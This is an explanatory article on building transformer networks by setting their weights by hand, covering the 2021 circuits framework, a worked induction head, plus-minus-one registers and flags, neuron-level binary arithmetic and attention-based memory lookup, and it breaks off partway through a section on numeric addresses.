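# Writing transformer weights by hand: registers, flags and compiled programs as a way to understand neural networks

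## What does it mean to write a transformer's weights by hand?

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. What it computes depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices, which developers almost always find by gradient descent. They run the network on data, measure the error in its outputs, adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeat until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses the individual weights, which is largely why the field of mechanistic interpretability exists. Its researchers take a trained network and try to work out which algorithm its weights implement.

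Instead of training a network, a few researchers and hobbyists choose an algorithm and set each weight themselves so that the network runs it, or they have a compiler such as Tracr compute the weights from a short, readable program. Most of these networks are tiny, and a conventional program could do the same job in a few lines. They are useful because their builder can say what every weight is for, which nobody can yet do for a large trained model.

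### The parts of a decoder transformer

GPT-type models are *decoder* transformers. They take a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and produce one score, a *logit*, for each vocabulary entry that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

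Between its input tokens and output logits, the model keeps one vector for each token position, called the *residual stream*. Each vector starts as the token's entry in an *embedding* table, and many designs add a second vector that depends on the position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of *attention heads* followed by an *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), and each component adds its result to the stream. After the last layer, the *unembedding* computes the logits by taking the dot product of the final vector with one fixed vector per vocabulary entry. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, a blog post that rebuilds the architecture as ordinary code, uses the dimensions of GPT-3, which has 96 layers of 96 heads each and a stream of 12,288 coordinates.

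Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head has four matrices. At every position $i$ it computes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$ from the stream vector $x_i$. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at an earlier position $j$ (or at $i$ itself) is the attention score, and softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at $i$:

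$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

An MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes the dot product of the stream with an input vector, adds a constant, applies a nonlinear function, and adds an output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. With the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, neurons can compute logical operations. The hobbyist post *Hard-Coding Neural Computation* describes a toy network that should mark "yum" if the input contains an apple or a banana, and "yuck" only if it contains both a cherry and a durian. A reader pointed out that three neurons are enough. If each fruit's coordinate is 1 when the fruit is present and 0 otherwise, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{apple}+\text{banana}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{apple}+\text{banana}-1)$ is an OR, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{cherry}+\text{durian}-1)$ is an AND.

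### The 2021 framework

Most hand construction today uses a way of thinking about transformers that comes from a paper on reverse-engineering them, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In it, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied small trained transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They rewrote the arithmetic above in an equivalent form that is slower to run but easier to reason about.

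"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" treats the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from the stream by a linear projection and writes to it by addition, so whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. A head often has only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds or thousands, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces without interfering with each other.

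The framework's treatment of the attention head matters most for builders. The head's four matrices act only in pairs, which Elhage and colleagues call circuits. The *QK circuit*, $W_Q^\top W_K$, determines where the head attends, since the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$. The *OV circuit*, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies. For each unit of attention on $j$, the head adds $W_O W_V\, x_j$ to position $i$. With the attention weights fixed at values recorded from another run, the output of an attention-only model is a linear function of its input tokens.

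This factoring imposes a limit that appears in trained one-layer models and also applies to weights chosen by hand. A head that attends to "keep" and raises the probability of both "in mind" and "at bay" must also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind", because the OV circuit's output depends only on the source token ("keep"), not on the current word ("in" or "at").

A second-layer head can form its queries, keys or values using what first-layer heads have added to the stream. The paper calls these Q-, K- and V-composition. Multiplying the earlier head's $W_O$ by the later head's reading matrix shows whether the later head reads what the earlier one wrote. If the product is zero, the two heads do not interact.

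Finally, the stream has no *privileged basis*. If every matrix that writes to the stream is multiplied by a rotation $R$, and every matrix that reads from it undoes that rotation, the internal vectors change but the model's behaviour does not. Coordinate 7 therefore has no reason to stand for anything in particular. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) later qualified this by showing that training can make some coordinates unusual, even though the symmetry holds for what a transformer computes. In a trained model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with abnormally large values, which should not happen if all directions are alike. Yet rotating a trained model left its loss practically unchanged, and models trained with a different random rotation at every read and write did as well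 as the ordinary one. They provisionally attributed the large values to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### Running the analysis forwards

Someone writing a transformer's weights by hand first decides what each coordinate of its internal vectors will represent. For example, three coordinates might hold the current token and four others its position. The builder can choose these assignments freely because the coordinates have no built-in meaning, and then solves for matrices that read from and write to the right coordinates. In a trained model, the meaningful directions already exist, and anyone trying to understand the model has to find them.

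Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) describe the procedure in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, and credit the 2021 framework for much of their method. They start from a transformer whose weights are all zero, so every head and MLP outputs zero and the embedding passes through all the layers unchanged. They divide the coordinates into named registers and flags, then add one head or a few neurons at a time. To make a head read certain coordinates, they set $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to *selector matrices*, which have a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. They use $W_O$ to write the result to whichever coordinates they want. Coordinates that a component does not write to keep their old values, so a new component cannot interfere with an old one unless the builder lets their coordinates overlap.

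To simplify the framework, Elhage and colleagues ignore layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each read to keep training stable. They also drop constant terms, which can be replaced by a coordinate that always holds 1. Brösamle and Eckstein also leave out normalisation, but note that their constructions could be adapted to it.

### A worked case: continuing a repeated sequence

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B, C and a start marker, and the model should continue repetitions. After "A B A" it should predict B, because B followed A last time. One attention layer cannot do this. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the B and the second A initially have no information in common, so nothing in the B's vector could make the second A attend to it. A head in an earlier layer must first add information about the preceding A to the B's vector.

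Give the stream 13 coordinates. Coordinates 0–2 hold the current token (A is 1,0,0; B is 0,1,0; C is 0,0,1; the start marker is all zeros). Coordinates 3–5 are for the previous token and 6–8 for the prediction, and both groups begin empty. Coordinates 9–12 hold the position, with a 1 in the slot for that position. In blocks that follow this order, and with $I$ for an identity matrix, the copying half of the first head is

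$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I_3 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ I_3 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is a 13-by-13 matrix with only three nonzero entries, which carry coordinates 0–2 of the source position into coordinates 3–5 of the destination. To make the source the previous position, let the key be the position itself and the query be the position shifted back by one:

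$$W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & I_4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & cS \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The query at position 3 is $c$ in the slot for position 2 and zero elsewhere, so position 2 scores $c$ and every other position scores 0. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so $c$ has to be large. With $c = 20$, more than 99.99% of the attention lands on the previous token, which makes this a *previous-token head*.

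The head in the next layer compares the current token with what the previous-token head left behind. Its queries read coordinates 0–2, its keys read coordinates 3–5, and it copies the current-token coordinates of whatever it finds into 6–8, where the unembedding reads off the prediction:

$$W_Q' = \begin{pmatrix} cI_3 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I_3 & 0 & H \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V' = \begin{pmatrix} I_3 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ I_3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

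$H$ is a 3-by-4 matrix with ½ throughout its first column and zeros elsewhere. It gives the start marker a score of $c/2$ for any letter, so the marker scores below a match and above everything else. For the second A, at position 3, the scores are as follows.

| Position | Token | Previous-token coordinates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0, 0, 0 | $c/2$ |
| 1 | A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1, 0, 0 | $c$ |
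| 3 | A | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

Attention goes to position 2 and the head copies B. When the current letter has not occurred before, attention goes to the start marker, and the head writes almost nothing because the marker's token coordinates are zero. Without $H$, a head with no match would spread its attention over every visible position and write a mixture of their tokens.

This second head is an *induction head*, and the arrangement is called K-composition. The product $W_K' W_O W_V$ equals $\begin{pmatrix} I_3 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, so each key encodes the identity of the token one place earlier. If A has occurred twice before, followed once by B and once by C, the head splits its attention evenly and B and C get equal scores. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends the design to longer contexts in a proof that specifies every weight of a two-layer transformer. The first layer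 has $k$ copying heads, one for each of the last $k$ positions. A single head in the second layer compares the current $k$-token context with all earlier ones and pools the tokens that followed them into a probability distribution.

### Why builders do it

The 2021 framework came with a set of exercises in which the reader writes out the entries of attention matrices. The Anthropic team explains in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it had found this forced an understanding down to individual parameters, "not blurring over any confusions". The first exercise uses a 16-coordinate stream and two heads that both look one token back. One copies coordinates 0–3 into 8–11. The other, a layer later, copies four coordinates from the previous token: three that had not been moved before and one that the first head had already moved there from the token before that. Together the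 heads use seven eighths of their capacity to look one token back and one eighth to look two back, although neither attends two tokens back. The exercise suggests that a head in a trained model need not have only one job.

The exercises also include building induction heads with two algorithms, both of which continue repeated text. One is the K-composition just described. In the other, called pointer arithmetic, the first head finds an earlier copy of the current token and brings back its *position*, and the second head adds one to that position and attends there. The pointer version needs position vectors in the residual stream, which are absent in models with rotary encoding, a common scheme that applies position only inside the attention scores.

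Other builders give much the same reason. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, on vgel.me, describes an evening spent assigning every weight of a small GPT-2-style model that continues the pattern "aabaab…". The aim was to learn how a query differs from a key, which the standard introductions had left unclear. The model has eight stream coordinates and one head, which attends equally to the last two tokens and averages their values, +1 for "a" and −1 for "b". An average of 1 means the last two tokens were both "a", so "b" comes next; an average of 0 means "a" comes next. Leviathan (2022), in *The Esoteric Programming Language at the Heart of Modern AI*, wanted to know how a language model could sort a list or add two decimal numbers, found no satisfying answer online, and implemented such programs by hand in a production-grade decoder.

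*Teaser*, a post by the programmer MadHatter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, reports hand-set transformers that translate English into French on a toy corpus of about 150 sentences and judge whether a couple of hundred sentences are grammatical. MadHatter hoped that people who understood a language model in "excruciating detail" could predict how it would misunderstand them. In the follow-up post, one attention head helps tell "She saw a red apple" from "She saw a red" by checking for a noun just after each adjective and marking the adjective as "licensed" if there is one. The head can use later words because the model is an encoder; a decoder cannot. One reader objected that hand-written grammars have long fallen short in language processing, and that putting the rules into weights does not make them more complete.

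Another objection, in the comments on *Teaser*, applies to hand-written weights in general. A commenter had hand-coded a network that played a gridworld, a simple navigation game, optimally. Gradient descent then learned a very different algorithm for the same game. Part of the reason was that the hand-coded network only had to pick the right move, so its estimated values for different moves were often nearly equal. The loss function rewarded wider gaps, and the trained network had them, though they made no difference to play. The comment is an anecdote without numbers, but the mechanism is general, because a builder stops when the output is right, while training continues as long as the loss can fall. The commenter advised looking at the trained network too. In the second thread, MadHatter largely accepted the point, conceding a "potentially huge gap" between the uses a person can think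 of for a component and those that gradient descent finds. A hand-built network proves that the architecture can do something in a certain way, but not that any trained model does it that way.

There is fairly good evidence that induction heads in trained models work like the hand-built one. In a replication published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention scores in trained two-layer models with idealised ones. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss increase that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a rule much like the one in the table (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered about 65%, and also letting it match on the last two tokens added another 10%. The trained previous-token head also copied its information into a new subspace, as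 the hand-built one does. This agreement is weaker support for building by hand than it looks, since Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in trained models first and wrote the exercises afterwards. Induction heads in trained models also work alongside other components. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examines, but in one of them, pythia-70m, removing the MLP in the same layer hurt the copying of repeated text more than removing the top induction head did.

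## How is the residual stream divided into registers and flags?

The two-head model above had 13 coordinates in four blocks, and neither head had to replace anything. A network that does arithmetic needs more blocks and has to change their contents, although its layers can only add to the stream. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) solves this by requiring every coordinate of the stream to be exactly +1 or −1 before and after every attention or MLP step.

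The weights come from a proof that a transformer can simulate a word-RAM, a simple model of a computer in which every register and memory cell holds a $w$-bit number. Each head follows a special rule, exact-match attention, and reads only the latest earlier position whose key equals the query. The layout of the residual stream hardly depends on this rule. The stream has $9w+62$ coordinates, which the table groups by purpose.

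| Fields | Coordinates | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1 | the constant +1 |
| tok | 10 | the current token |
| dist, near, out and others | $w+12$ | where the token stands in the sequence and what role it has |
| win, addr, wtype | $2w+1$ | the number spelled out by the last $w$ tokens; the address and type of a stored value |
| A, B | $2w$ | operands |
| X, Y, Z, Q | $4w$ | workspace |
| load, store, op and others | 19 | the decoded instruction |
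| carry, eq, lt, iszero | 4 | arithmetic flags |
| write, stop and others | 5 | what the current step will do |
| next | 10 | the predicted token |

A flag is a single coordinate, such as carry, with +1 for true. A register is a field of $w$ coordinates, such as A or X, that holds a number in binary, most significant bit first. Registers use the plus-minus-one code, which writes the bit 1 as +1 and the bit 0 as −1, so for $w=3$ the number 5 is (+1, −1, +1). For short lists of alternatives, such as the ten possible tokens, Brösamle uses a one-hot field, which has one coordinate per alternative and +1 only in the coordinate for the alternative that applies. With 64-bit numbers, the whole stream has 638 coordinates, about a twentieth of the width of GPT-3.

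Here, a register is a group of coordinates in the residual stream, and every position has its own copy. The word has two other meanings. The simulated computer also has registers, but the network writes their contents into the token sequence bit by bit, and they enter the stream only when an instruction needs them. In vision models, "register tokens" are extra positions that developers append to the sequence of image patches, and a trained model can use them to store information about the whole image.

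A register holds −1 in every coordinate until something writes to it, so an empty register looks the same as one that holds the number 0. This suits a simulated memory, because cells that no instruction has written to contain 0. In Brösamle and Eckstein's earlier construction, coordinates can also be 0. An empty register there is all zeros, and the number 0 is all −1. Neurons that detect a number in a register then stay inactive when it is empty, without needing a flag. But clearing a register takes two neurons per coordinate instead of one, because one has to remove a +1 and the other a −1.

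### A neuron that recognises one pattern

Suppose a neuron should respond only when $k$ chosen coordinates show a particular pattern of signs $s_1,\dots,s_k$. Its builder uses those signs as the incoming weights, sets all other incoming weights to zero, and adds the constant $1-k$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1x_1+s_2x_2+\dots+s_kx_k+1-k)$$

When all $k$ coordinates match, every product is +1, the sum is $k$ and the neuron outputs 1. Each mismatch turns a +1 into a −1, which lowers the sum by 2. With $m \geq 1$ mismatches, the value inside the ReLU is $1-2m$, which is negative, so the neuron outputs 0. For example, a neuron that detects the number 5 in a three-bit register has weights +1, −1, +1 and constant −2. The number 5 gives $3-2=1$. The number 7 differs in one bit and gives $1-2=-1$, so the neuron outputs 0.

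A single neuron can therefore compute the AND of any number of conditions, and NOT needs no extra neuron because it only changes the sign of a weight. An OR takes one neuron per alternative, all writing to the same flag. For example, Brösamle's flag ctrl marks the positions where the network computes what to write next. Three kinds of token qualify, and each has its own neuron that sets the flag. No token is of two kinds, so at most one of these neurons fires and the flag needs no correction term. The apple-or-banana network in the previous section needed one because both fruits could be present at once.

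*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for hand-set weights, bases a general method on a similar neuron. To compute any true-or-false function of $m$ bits in one MLP, it uses one neuron for each of the $2^m$ input patterns and gives that neuron an outgoing weight of 1 if the function is true for its pattern. This is infeasible for two 32-bit numbers, but two bits and a carry need only eight neurons.

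### Overwriting in a stream that only adds

In Brösamle's construction, a neuron's outgoing weights are +2, −2 or 0, because the only change a coordinate can undergo is a flip: adding 2 turns −1 into +1, and subtracting 2 turns it back. So a neuron that replaces a bit has to take the old value into account. To copy a source bit $s$ into a target bit $t$, one neuron looks for a source of +1 with a target of −1, and another looks for the reverse:

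$$t \leftarrow t + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s-1)$$

If the two bits are already equal, both neurons output 0. To make the copy depend on a flag $g$, the builder adds $g$ as one more condition, which means a further incoming weight of +1 and a constant that is lower by 1:

$$t \leftarrow t + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g+s-t-2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g+t-s-2)$$

When $g$ is −1, neither neuron can fire and $t$ keeps its value. Clearing a bit under the same flag takes one neuron, $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g+t-1)$, which fires only if the flag is on and the bit is +1. Copying a whole register takes $2w$ neurons, and clearing one takes $w$. Writing a fixed number into a cleared register takes one neuron, with an outgoing weight of +2 for every bit that should become 1. A single layer can swap the contents of two registers without temporary storage, because all its neurons read the stream before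 any of them writes.

Nearly every operation needs a flag of this kind, because an MLP applies the same weights at every position. Without flags, the neurons that add A and B would run at every token, including those that only spell out a number. In Brösamle's construction, the arithmetic neurons read flags that are on only at the positions where the network computes a step of the program or a piece of the output. Everywhere else, the workspace keeps its default values until the last layer.

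The scheme fails if two neurons flip the same coordinate at once, because starting from −1, two additions of 2 give +3. A neuron meant to fire only when three coordinates are all +1 would then also fire on (+3, +1, −1), since the surplus in the first coordinate offsets the −1 in the third. The clearing neuron above would output 3 instead of 1, subtract 6, and leave the coordinate at −3. Brösamle therefore gives any two neurons in a layer that write to the same coordinate mutually exclusive conditions. Usually one requires a flag to be on and the other requires it to be off, or they require different values of a one-hot field. For the comparison "less than or equal", one neuron fires on the flag lt and another on eq, which are never both on.

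Several neurons can change the same coordinate at once, as long as the total change is right. Brösamle and Eckstein allow only the weights −1, 0 and 1, so a single neuron can move a coordinate only halfway from −1 to +1. They therefore use two identical neurons for each flip, which always fire together.

Attention heads also add to the stream. Brösamle's heads use the constant field called one to read a bit $x$ as $x+1$, which is either 0 or 2. Adding this to a target that holds −1 gives $x$. If no earlier position matches, the head adds nothing and the target stays at −1. Because the target has to be clear beforehand, the MLP two layers before the arithmetic begins clears X and Y at the positions where the network works out a step. Until then, these registers hold the numbers of the simulated registers to be read. Afterwards, X receives a value from memory or the result of a calculation,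 and finally the value that the network will write out.

An older way to overwrite works for arbitrary numbers. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, simulate a simple computer by feeding a transformer's output back in as its input, and they add the new value minus the old one. Their reading head matches its own position as well as the one it is looking for, so it returns the average of the old value $v$ and the new value $u$. It puts this average in a temporary register. The MLP then adds twice the difference between the average and $v$, which is $u-v$, and so leaves $u$. To empty the temporary register, two neurons per coordinate compute

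$$x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=0$$

which holds for any $x$, whereas Brösamle's single clearing neuron relies on $x$ being +1 or −1.

A builder can avoid overwriting values if the residual stream has enough coordinates. Yang and colleagues note that theoretical constructions typically have each layer write only to coordinates that are still zero, so every coordinate receives a value once and later layers can read it. The stream then works like a program that never reassigns a variable. But longer calculations need a wider stream, and a network that runs in a loop eventually has to reuse its coordinates.

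Separate space can still be safer when two components run at the same time. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) is another computer inside a looped transformer. The residual stream in its standard version has 155 coordinates, and its registers again use the plus-minus-one code. One head fetches a value from an address, and another searches memory for a value. Both run on every step, whether or not the current instruction needs them, so the first has a temporary register for the address it must match and the second has its own for the value. If they shared a register, the two heads would interfere with each other.

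### Adding 3 and 1

Take $w=3$, with 3 in register A and 1 in register B. The sum goes into X, which starts out clear, and the carry flag starts at −1. The network adds as people do on paper, from the lowest bit upwards, but in binary and with one layer per bit. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two operand bits that the current layer handles, and $x$ for the corresponding bit of X. Six neurons are enough:

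| Neuron | $a$ | $b$ | carry | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +2 to $x$ |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 to $x$ |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 to $x$ |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 to $x$ |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +2 to carry |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 to carry |

Neurons 1 to 4 write the sum bit, which is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs (the two operand bits and the carry) are 1. The carry changes only when the operand bits are equal and differ from it, and neurons 5 and 6 handle those two cases. Each neuron also has the flag that marks the instruction as an addition as a condition, which makes four conditions in total, so its constant is −3.

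In the first layer both operand bits are +1 and the carry is −1. Neuron 5 computes $1+1+1+1-3=1$ and turns the carry on. Neuron 4 has one mismatch and gets $2-3=-1$, so it does not fire and the sum bit stays at −1. None of the other neurons fire either. In the second layer the operand bits are +1 and −1 and the carry is +1, which matches none of the six rows. The sum bit therefore stays 0 and the carry stays on, which is correct because one plus zero plus a carry of one is binary 10. The third layer has two operand bits of −1 and a carry of +1. Neurons 3 and 6 both fire, but they write to different coordinates.

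| | A | B | Carry | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| After the first layer | −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | +1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| After the second layer | −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | +1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| After the third layer | −1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | +1, −1, −1 |

X now holds binary 100, which is 4. Brösamle uses eight neurons for each bit, one for every combination of the three inputs, but three of those combinations need no change. Neurons 3 and 6 also have the same condition, so one neuron with two outgoing weights could replace both, which would bring the number down to five.

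The calculation takes three layers because each layer needs the carry from the one before. Adding exactly 1 is quicker. For each bit, Brösamle uses a neuron that fires if that bit is 0 and all lower bits are 1, setting the bit and clearing the lower ones. Going from 3 to 4 takes a single neuron, which fires on (−1, +1, +1) and adds (+2, −2, −2).

To compare two numbers, A and B, the network goes through their bits in the opposite direction, from the most significant to the least. The flag eq starts at +1, which means that no difference has been found yet. At the first bit where A and B differ, a neuron turns eq off, and it also turns lt on if A has the 0 and B has the 1. The neurons for later bits act only when eq is on, so they cannot change the result. The same flag is also used to find the highest 1 in a number, where it means that no 1 has been found yet.

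General addition and subtraction can also fit into one layer, at the cost of larger weights. Turkcan subtracts 8-bit numbers this way. Take the result bit with place value $P$ (1, 2, 4 and so on), and let $D$ be the difference between the two operands when all higher bits are left out. The result bit, in the plus-minus-one code, is

$$r = 2\left([D\ge -P]+[D\le -1]+[D\ge P]\right)-3$$

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the middle bit of $3-1$, $P=2$ and $D=2$. The first and third conditions hold, so $r=+1$, which is right because 2 is binary 010. Each bracket takes two ReLU neurons, so a result bit takes six, and Turkcan checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs. But the highest bit now enters $D$ with a weight of 64, and an error of 0.01 in that coordinate shifts $D$ by 0.64. The layer before the subtraction therefore first rounds both operands back to exactly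 ±1. Brösamle's adder takes $w$ layers, but its incoming weights are only ever +1 or −1.

### Why not one coordinate per value, or one number?

The stream could also store the same information as a one-hot code, which gives each possible value its own coordinate, or, at the opposite extreme, as the number itself in a single coordinate.

| Code | Coordinates for $N$ values | Logic | Tolerance of noise |
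|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | $N$ | one weight tests for a value; arithmetic takes on the order of $N$ neurons | same for any $N$ |
| Plus-minus-one | $\log_2 N$ | one neuron tests for a value; single bits are directly readable | same for any $N$ |
| Single number | 1 | sums are easy; tests and bits are hard | clean-up grows with $N$ |

For a 16-bit number, a one-hot code takes 65,536 coordinates, a binary code takes 16, and a single scalar takes 1. One-hot fields suit short lists, and Brösamle uses them for those. A neuron needs only one incoming weight to test a flag such as "the instruction is an addition", and two neurons that test for different entries in the same field can never fire together. Builders can also fit a one-hot code into fewer dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, but then the values interfere a little.

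When a value is stored as a single number, addition is a weighted sum. Comparisons are harder because the output of a ReLU network cannot jump from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues replace the jump with a steep ramp, which gives the right answer only if no input falls on the ramp. Extracting bits is harder still. The lowest bit changes each time the number increases by 1, and a single MLP layer needs about as many neurons as there are values to compute a function with that many bends.

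Single numbers also have limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216. In Brösamle's network, no intermediate value exceeds $2w+3$ in size, where $w$ is the word length in bits (or 11, for very short words). When the network computes with 32-bit numbers, which go up to about 4.3 billion, its intermediate values therefore never exceed 67. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that rounding can also break older proofs that pack positions into single numbers, at short context lengths and even with 32-bit precision. They argue that their own construction tolerates the common 16-bit format bfloat16 up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

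Noise matters because ordinary softmax attention never copies a value perfectly. One mismatch leaves the pattern neuron's sum at −1, so the neuron stays silent as long as the errors in its inputs add up to less than 1. With flags of 0 and 1, as Brösamle and Eckstein use them, a single wrong flag lowers the sum only to 0, so any positive error gets through. With either kind of flag, a neuron that fires passes its errors on. If each of four inputs is off by up to 0.01, the neuron's output is off by up to 0.04, and the outgoing weight of 2 doubles that to 0.08. Over many layers, these errors can grow until bits are wrong.

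The remedy is to round each coordinate back to a legal value. Brösamle and Eckstein add an MLP after each attention step that returns any value within ¼ of −1, 0 or +1 to exactly that value, which doubles the number of layers. Loom's last layer does the same for memory and the program counter, rounding values within 0.1 of ±1. Rounding a coordinate takes only a few neurons because it has only two or three legal values. For a coordinate with a thousand legal values, the MLP would need a step for each one. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that this rules the method out for constructions whose coordinates take more values as the context grows.

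Allowing only ±1 also makes layer normalisation, which most hand constructions leave out, easier to handle. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the stream by the root mean square of its coordinates. If every coordinate is +1 or −1, the root mean square is always 1, so the division changes nothing. If empty registers hold zeros, the root mean square depends on how many registers are in use. The original version of layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so Yang and colleagues recommend storing each truth value as a pair, (−1, +1) for true and (+1, −1) for false or the other way round. This keeps the mean at zero but doubles the width. They conclude that no single code for truth values has every property a builder would want, and suggest switching between codes where necessary.

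*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) shows what a builder loses by not storing numbers as bits. With a number's bits in the residual stream, a dot product can test whether two numbers are equal, each bit can be read separately, and the network can write the number out as tokens and read it back. But the stream has to widen as the numbers get longer. A fixed-width stream needs another code, and no one has shown that a plain transformer can convert a number's written-out bits back into that code.

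The equality test works better with ±1 than with 0 and 1. With ±1, the dot product of two $w$-bit registers is the number of matching bits minus the number of differing ones, so it is $w$ if the registers are equal and at most $w-2$ otherwise. With 0 and 1, 001 has the same dot product, 1, with itself, 011 and 111. Attention scores are dot products, which is why Giannou and colleagues had already used ±1 for their addresses in 2023.

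## How does attention fetch a value from the right place?

When a program gives a computer's memory an address, the hardware returns the contents stored there. An attention head can look up values in the same way. The query is the address to look up, the key at each earlier position is an address, and the value at that position is the content stored under that address.

With $w$-bit addresses in the plus-minus-one code, the score is the number of matching bits minus the number of differing ones. If $h$ bits differ, that is

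$$(w-h)-h = w-2h$$

With three-bit addresses ($w=3$), a query for address 5 (+1, −1, +1) scores 3 against address 5, 1 against address 7 (which differs in one bit), and −3 against address 2 (which differs in all three). The right address always scores at least 2 more than any other, however long the addresses are.

### How much leaks to the wrong addresses

Softmax gives every position some weight, so the head returns a mixture of all the contents. Suppose each of the $2^w$ addresses occurs exactly once and the builder multiplies all scores by $c$. Since $\binom{w}{h}$ addresses differ from the wanted one in $h$ bits, the exponentials add up to

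$$\sum_{h=0}^{w}\binom{w}{h}e^{c(w-2h)}=(e^{c}+e^{-c})^w$$

The right address contributes $e^{cw}$ to this sum, so its share of the attention is $1/(1+e^{-2c})^w$. The rest leaks to wrong addresses, and for large $c$ this leak is about $we^{-2c}$. With ten bits, all 1,024 addresses present and $c=10$, it is $10e^{-20}$, or about 2 parts in 100 million. Smaller multipliers do much worse:

| Multiplier $c$ | Attention on the right address | Leak | Largest error in a copied bit |
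|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 72% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 83% | 17% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 99.999998% | 0.000002% | 0.00000004 |

At $c=1$, the ten addresses that differ in a single bit together get 38% of the attention, more than the right address. Standard attention also divides each score by the square root of the number of coordinates in the key. With ten coordinates and no other scaling, $c$ is about 0.32 and the right address gets 1.4% of the attention. Builders therefore put large numbers into $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

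The last column assumes the worst case, in which every wrong address holds the opposite bit. If the leak is $\varepsilon$, a +1 arrives as $(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon=1-2\varepsilon$. The rounding MLP described in the previous section tolerates errors of up to ¼, so $c=3$ is enough for it and $c=2$ is slightly too small. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) gives a looser limit for coordinates that are −1, 0 or +1, which an MLP can recover exactly if the right position gets more than two thirds of the attention. A +1 then arrives as more than ⅓ and a 0 as less than ⅓. Close to that limit, however, the two ranges almost touch, so the MLP needs a very steep step to separate them.

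A real token sequence can leak more, because many positions may hold the same near-miss address. If a million positions all held an address one bit away from the wanted one, the leak at $c=10$ would be about 0.2%. Brösamle and Eckstein bound the leak for any set of scores. If the best scaled score exceeds the next-best by $\beta$, the soft and hard attention weights over $n$ positions differ by at most $2ne^{-\beta}$ in total. To keep this bound fixed, $\beta$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the context length. Their version with a rounding MLP works once $\beta$ reaches $\ln(96n)$, which is 18.4 for a million tokens and 92 for $10^{38}$. With plus-minus-one addresses, $\beta$ is $2c$, so $c$ would be 9.2 and 46.

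### Two coordinates for any address

A builder can also store an address as a plain number and let the head compare numbers. If position $j$ has the key $(2j, -j^2)$ and the query for address $i$ is $(i, 1)$, the score is

$$2ij-j^2=i^2-(i-j)^2$$

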